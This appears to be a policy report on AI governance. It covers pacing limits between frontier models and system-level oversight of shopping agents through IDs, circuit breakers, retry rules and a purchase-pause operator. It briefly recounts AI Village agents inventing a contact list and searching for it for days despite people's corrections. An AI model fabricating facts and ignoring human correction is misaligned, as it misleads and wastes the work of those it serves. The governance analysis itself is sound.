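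Now suppose work on each successor cannot start until 60 days after the previous model is finished. By day 240 the developer has built two models, and it can never build more than about six a year, however fast development becomes. With a 14-day wait, it has built three models by day 240 and could eventually build about 26 a year. Real development would slow down less, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

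Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 days to competitive pressure on AI companies. Amodei also delayed the initial training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) quotes him calling this delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

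A company that waits alone may fall behind, so the wait needs to bind all the leading developers. Like a speed limit, it would be a rule that each one obeys separately for the benefit of all. But it would regulate how quickly companies build models, not what the resulting products do to one another, so shopping agents built on the delayed models could still empty the shelves.

Amodei would keep existing liability law alongside the new rules and divide responsibility according to fault. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this proposal and strongly supports it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The approach would keep pressure on a developer who meets every legal requirement but is careless in some other way.

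### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the rules impose fixed costs that large AI companies can absorb but that don't suit the many small custom models businesses use. For example, if compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $100 million budget.

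Limiting the rules to companies near the frontier addresses much of this concern, provided that the final law keeps the limit. A business that adapts a small model for its own use would not have to host evaluators. The burden would be heaviest for a company just large enough to be covered, which might otherwise catch up with Anthropic. Exempting small models also carries a risk, because VandeHei and Allen point out that people can download and customise some of them with few safeguards.

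The political scientist David Karpf had already objected to Amodei's first essay on the subject, published in September. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. He questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. His objection is stronger against voluntary promises and industry-run bodies than against a law that lets outsiders block Anthropic's own training runs, though Anthropic could still gain if the law slowed its rivals more.

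Sacks and Karpf give good reasons for Congress to take advice from people other than Amodei and to set the thresholds itself, but neither of them shows that the rules would fail to make the models safer.

### Other firms' products

Amodei's embedded evaluators are modeled on bank supervisors, and they would probably learn much more about a developer than they could from any report. But supervision inside individual banks did not prevent the losses from Archegos, because each bank saw only its own dealings with the fund.

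The same could happen with evaluators at three AI developers. Each might notice that their developer's model tends to stock up when a product becomes scarce, and reasonably consider this harmless or even helpful to the user. To foresee a shortage, someone would have to compare all three findings and know how many shopping agents run on each model. The developers might not know that number, because other firms build most of the agents and anyone can run a downloaded model without telling its maker.

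## What would system-level regulation of AI consist of?

To prevent the infant formula shortage, a regulator would need to know how many shopping agents were in use, which models they ran on and how much formula the shops had left. It would also need a way to slow the agents down within minutes. Researchers have proposed ways to do parts of this, mostly since 2025, but nobody has yet combined them into a working scheme.

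### Four requirements

Experience with banks, electricity grids and robotaxis suggests four requirements for any such scheme:

- **Sight of the interacting system.** Each bank that dealt with Archegos knew its own position, but none knew how much the fund had borrowed in total.
- **A measurable standard.** Grid operators have the N-1 rule. An official told only to "avoid systemic harm" would not know whether 5,000 or 50,000 orders an hour were too many.
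- **Authority over the participants.** During San Francisco's power cut, the mayor knew that a Waymo car was blocking a fire truck, but all he could do was text the company.
- **A tool that acts in time.** Virginia's data centres left the grid within seconds, too fast for any order from a control room.

Meeting one requirement very well does not make up for failing another. For example, an exact count of shopping agents would not have kept baby formula on the shelves if nobody could tell the agents to wait.

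### Number plates for agents

Much of the work on visibility starts with identifying agents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose technical systems and shared rules that sit outside the agents and shape how they interact. They compare training a model to behave well with training drivers, and their own proposals with traffic lights and emergency lanes.

The first proposal is to link each agent to a person or company responsible for it, as a number plate links a car to its keeper. The link doesn't have to be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when someone had a legal claim. Each running copy of an agent would also carry its own ID, so an investigator could trace a task that one agent had split among several helpers.

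Websites could also give agents a separate entrance, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. If a malicious instruction began spreading from agent to agent, a website could close that entrance while people continued to use the normal one. Chan and colleagues do not specify the rules for closing it. They also warn that agents might soon use ordinary web pages as easily as people do, which would give them less reason to use a separate entrance. Websites could attract them with faster pages and higher request limits.

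Certificates for well-behaved agents carry a risk, because a certificate that is easy to get is most useful to those with something to hide. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that websites with privacy certificates from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which works on the safety of interacting AI, prefer a comparison with shipping. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* points out that ships broadcast their position, speed and ownership, while most AI agents are virtually invisible. But a ship takes months to build, whereas anyone with enough computing power can start a thousand agents in minutes. A public register of agents would constantly be out of date, so a register of their owners seems more practical.

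The Cooperative AI Foundation has since set out a broader programme in *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, published in September 2026 after a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Besides agent IDs and model registers, it calls for tests of how agents behave with other systems, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, and early reporting of incidents. It would encourage good behaviour through liability, insurance and government purchasing standards. These incentives could work without a new regulator, but they take months or years to change what firms build and cannot stop a surge of orders that has already begun.

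### Control depends on who owns the agents

The Australian study by Reid and colleagues mostly identifies who could apply which control, rather than proposing a plan for regulation. It adds "singular governance", in which one organisation controls every agent, as a third tier alongside the federated settings and open environments described earlier.

An organisation in that position can cap the number of agents, make sure that stopping a lead agent also stops its helpers, and have agents pass one another forms instead of free text. In one of the study's examples, a contractor asks an office assistant for a flight to Sydney. The assistant passes the request on as a plain sentence, and the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive and books business class from the wrong airport. A form with an empty box for the departure airport would have made the booking agent stop and ask.

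Full control does not guarantee a quick response, though. In mid-2025, an agent in a public experiment called the AI Village invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took this as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The organisers eventually banned the agent that had invented the list, but such a ban applies only on the organisers' own platform.

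In a federated setting, authority comes from a contract or a platform's terms. Participants can agree to joint tests, a shared log that nobody can secretly alter, and automatic slowdowns when too many agents do the same thing. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest energy supplier, which then raises its price, so they all switch again. The researchers suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the purchase. Random delays would spread the purchases out, since agents that all waited the same ten minutes would still switch together.

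In an open environment, a firm can limit its own agents and distrust those of other firms, but it cannot see or slow the others' agents, and no infrastructure exists for monitoring all of them. A government that wants control over important transactions would therefore do best to move them into a federated setting, where someone already sets the terms.

### A market designed for agents

Researchers at Google DeepMind would go further and design the market itself. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from the possibility that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will first appear in a group of specialised agents. For example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a financial report that none could write alone.

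One proposal has four layers: market design, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. The agents would trade in a market with controlled connections to the outside world. Each agent would need an identity tied to a legal owner, and one taking on high-stakes work might have to pay a deposit that it would lose for misconduct.

Another option is to charge agents for the trouble they cause others. Tomašev and colleagues suggest very small taxes on contacts between agents, which would make floods of requests expensive. Under a hypothetical tax of a tenth of a cent per contact, an agent that asked 20 shops for a price would pay 2 cents, and one that asked 10,000 would pay $10. The tax would address how active agents are, which product standards do not, but it would also discourage some useful comparison shopping.

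If activity rose dangerously, automatic circuit breakers would start with the mildest response. They could raise costs or limit requests for particular agents or parts of the market, and would pause all non-essential activity only as a last resort. There would also be a procedure for restarting safely after an unnecessary stop.

The design assumes that somebody can refuse agents entry, which is realistic for a purpose-built market but not for the internet. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that a market with no barriers would in practice just be agents taking part in the existing human economy. Shopping agents have to buy real goods from real shops, so isolating them would defeat their purpose. Isolation makes more sense for experiments and high-risk sectors.

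### Warning signs inside AI laboratories

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) sets out the most detailed numerical scheme, which covers AI that developers use internally, before or instead of selling it. The scheme adapts the bank rules written after 2008. It has two layers, one for sharing warnings and one for deciding how tightly to restrict each model.

In the warning layer, developers' staff, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearing house, which would pass each report to a group of specialists with a prepared response plan. The clearing house would also track which laboratories shared training data, cloud providers or software tools, and look for patterns across companies. For example, it would trigger a warning if the same method of bypassing safeguards worked at two laboratories within one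 reporting period.

The other layer uses three measures. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing used in training, A is autonomy, and R is reach, the share of users and other software that the model can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1. Mehta imagines a research agent with C = 3 × 10^26 operations, A = 0.70 and R = 0.15. Multiplying them gives 3.15 × 10^25. But its developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so A might be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. The scheme uses these upper values, so a developer that hides information faces tighter restrictions. Here the result is 6.4 × 10^25, which is above the 5 × 10^25 threshold for the strictest tier.

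The second measure counts hours of safety testing, but gives less weight to hours from testers who work for the developer or have limited access to the model. In the example, 1,680 hours count as 588, below the required 1,000. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and the agent scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. Until an independent audit, the agent would lose its permission to change code that feeds into the company's products and could get no new users or tools.

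Mehta also wants requirements to tighten for all the leading laboratories when capabilities advance unusually fast. When an index triggered a review, officials would decide whether to tighten them and would have to explain their decision publicly. American bank regulators, who never raised their countercyclical buffer, were under less pressure to explain why.

The formula can miss growth in danger across the whole sector because it measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models. If every laboratory doubled the reach of its models, the total danger would grow, but every R and every ECAR would stay the same. A regulator would also need an absolute measure, such as the number of users or connected programs.

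The thresholds are placeholders, and Mehta acknowledges that the scheme could give false assurance by resembling bank regulation without the conditions that make it work. It would begin as a voluntary pilot because no American agency has a mandate to require these reports, though voluntary rules for the electric grid did not prevent the 2003 blackout.

| Proposal | Sight | Measurable standard | Authority | Tool that acts in time |
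|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Agent IDs, incident reports | Left open | Mostly voluntary adoption | Closing the agents' channel |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | IDs, model registers, monitoring | Joint tests | Liability, insurance, purchasing rules | Automatic containment |
| Reid and colleagues | Possible in federated settings | Depends on the setting | Contracts and platform terms | Delays and slowdowns |
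| Tomašev and colleagues | Market-wide logs | Risk indicators, partly secret | A market that can refuse entry | Circuit breakers in stages |
| Mehta | Reports from laboratories | Three measures with provisional thresholds | Voluntary at first | Restrictions on internal models |

### An illustrative design for shopping and payment agents

The proposals offer many tools but little authority to use them. One way to supply that authority would be to regulate the firms that AI agents must deal with to buy something. The design below is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. A law in one country would give a system operator powers over the large online marketplaces and payment firms, perhaps twenty companies, instead of over every agent.

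| Information | Who provides it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A mark showing that an agent is buying | The agent's maker | The shop and the payment firm, at each purchase |
| The owner's identity | The owner | The payment firm; anyone else needs a court order |
| Agent orders by product, region and agent maker | Marketplaces | The operator, every minute |
| Remaining stock of essential goods | Marketplaces | The operator, every minute |
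| Model supplier, backup supplier and retry settings | The agent's maker | The operator, whenever they change |

An interface rule could limit how often AI agents retry failed requests. Suppose 20,000 agents try to reach an online shop that can answer 1,000 requests per second. If each agent retries every second, the site receives 20,000 requests per second and crashes. The rule could make each agent wait a random time after a failed attempt, up to 10 seconds at first, with that maximum doubling after each further failure. The average wait would rise from 5 seconds to 10, 20 and then 40, so the load would fall from about 4,000 requests per second to 500.

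The waits have to be random, since agents that all waited exactly 40 seconds would return in the same second. The rule also adjusts to the size of the crowd, because requests fail when too many agents are trying, and each failure doubles an agent's average wait. With 200,000 agents, the average wait would rise to about five minutes, which would bring the load down to roughly 600 requests per second. A regulator could check all this by testing a single agent.

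The design limits each model supplier to 40% of all agent purchases, because the failure of a larger supplier could overload the others. If a supplier with a share *s* fails and its agents switch to other suppliers, the others' load rises by *s*/(1 − *s*). A share of 40% would add 67% to their load, while a share of 60% would add 150%, which they would struggle to handle. If a supplier stays above the limit for three months, the largest agent makers have a year to move some of their purchases elsewhere, and they must test their backup supplier every quarter.

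This limit would help with outages more than with mistakes, because models from different companies often get the same things wrong. It could also force some firms to use a worse model, so it might be better to start with the tested backups and add the limit only if they were not enough.

The operator's software pauses AI agents' purchases of a product for 15 minutes if orders reach ten times their usual level for that hour and stocks are on course to run out within a day. People can still buy the product themselves or manually confirm a purchase their agent has prepared.

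In the formula shortage, suppose shops in the region hold 50,000 tins and normally sell 1,000 an hour. After the factory closes, the agents of 10,000 households each order eight tins within the hour. The shelves would be empty in about 38 minutes. If the pause began after two minutes, about 47,000 tins would be left.

The pause alone would only postpone the shortage, since the same orders would return 15 minutes later unless something changed in the meantime. If each of those households could then buy only two tins through its agent that week, the agents would buy at most 20,000 more, leaving about 27,000 for everyone else.

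**Orders and appeals.** The software may start a pause, and the operator's staff may extend it to two hours. By then the consumer protection authority has to decide whether to limit purchases, because rationing is too serious a decision to leave to the operator. Shops, agent makers and consumer groups may appeal to an independent tribunal, which rules within five working days. The tribunal can lift any remaining limits, award compensation and order the operator to change a threshold.

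The design meets the four requirements only for purchases that go through the firms it covers. If agents bought directly from hundreds of small shops, the payment firms might notice a rise in spending but would not know what the agents were buying.

### Objections to an operator for AI agents

No organization now operates the whole population of AI agents, and it is hard to imagine one that could, but an operator can be useful without controlling every agent. Payment firms hold much the same position in shopping as stock exchanges do in trading, because purchases have to go through them. Nobody holds a comparable position where agents only exchange information, so a design that relies on an operator would not transfer to an open network of research or personal assistants.

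Agents also cross borders easily. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), which draws on interviews with AI companies and other experts, lists cross-border disputes and liability among the unsettled issues. Mehta proposes copying bank regulation, in which an international committee agrees on standards and national authorities enforce them. The problem is smaller for physical goods. A tin of formula has to reach a local address, so a country can set conditions for the shop that sells it, wherever the agent runs. A country can't control purely digital services this way.

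Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to regulate because no authority can recall them. Chan and colleagues accept that no intermediary can monitor an agent running on its owner's computer, and they rely on reports from those who deal with it. In the shopping design, that agent would still need a way to pay. But it could pretend to be a person, and tests for telling people from programs are unreliable, so shops would also have to limit purchases through the human entrance, at least during a shortage. An owner could also get around a per-agent limit by running many agents, so the limits have to apply to the household or payer.

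Monitoring purchases threatens privacy because what people buy can reveal an illness or a pregnancy. Chan and colleagues add that losing anonymity can discourage whistleblowers. In the design, the operator receives only totals. Totals for a small village could still expose one family, so the operator should combine small areas. Banks have shown that this kind of sharing is possible. In a 2025 trial cited by Reid and colleagues, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

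Tracing a harmful agent may not require a register of owners. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a method in which an investigator plants distinctive wording where the agent will read it, and the company that supplies the agent searches its records for that wording. The method traced agents almost perfectly when their owners weren't trying to hide, and a subtler version still worked when they were. But it depends on a supplier's records, so it would not work on an agent that its owner runs privately.

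Mehta warns that a government could also misuse the operator, since officials might use safety reports for surveillance or to punish companies that have fallen out of favour. Legal limits on how officials may use the data would help, as would a date on which the operator's powers expire unless the legislature renews them. The expiry date matters most for a scheme that starts out voluntary, because a later government could take it over without building anything new.

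Thresholds are easy to game if everybody knows them. Agents could keep their orders at nine times the usual level, or rush to buy just before the pause, much as Chinese investors apparently did in 2016. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore keep the exact triggers secret and change them over time. But secrecy makes appeals harder, because a shop can't argue that the operator broke a rule the shop has never seen. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a range for the trigger and the maximum length of a pause, and to reveal the exact figure afterwards.

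Requiring two signals reduces false alarms. Suppose each goes off wrongly on 2% of ordinary days and catches 95% of real surges. If their errors are independent, both go off wrongly on 0.04% of ordinary days, or about once in seven years, and they still catch about 90% of surges. Real signals would not be fully independent. On the first day of a big sale, for example, orders would soar and stocks would fall even though nothing was wrong, so the operator would have to adjust the usual level for such days.

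### What exists in late 2026

Some of the pieces are already in use. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorise an agent to pay. Reid and colleagues report that the shop and the banks involved can each recognise that an agent made the purchase. Visa and the payment company Stripe introduced similar services around the same time. Agents from different firms can also communicate through shared protocols, which are voluntary.

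Legal authority for system-level regulation exists mainly in fields related to AI. Exchanges can halt trading, California's emergency officials can clear robotaxis from an area, and EU financial authorities supervise 19 critical technology suppliers. The EU can also require very large platforms to act in a crisis, but not within minutes.

| Part of the design | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Recognising an agent when it pays | In commercial use |
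| Linking an agent to a responsible owner | Advised by Singapore's voluntary framework; no shared register |
| Joint tests of different firms' agents | Early projects |
| Compulsory retry rule for shopping agents | On paper |
| Live count of agents' orders across marketplaces | On paper |
| Limit on dependence on one model supplier | On paper; supervision of critical suppliers exists in finance |
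| Pause on agents' purchases across marketplaces | On paper |
| Mehta's measures for models inside laboratories | On paper, with a voluntary pilot proposed |

The retry rule would be the easiest to introduce of the parts that have only been proposed. Websites can already tell a program how long to wait before trying again, and a rule could simply require shopping agents to obey. The live count of orders should come before any power to pause them, because an operator needs a record of the usual number to recognise when orders reach ten times that level. Payment firms that can already recognise agents could start collecting part of that record now, without the power to stop purchases.
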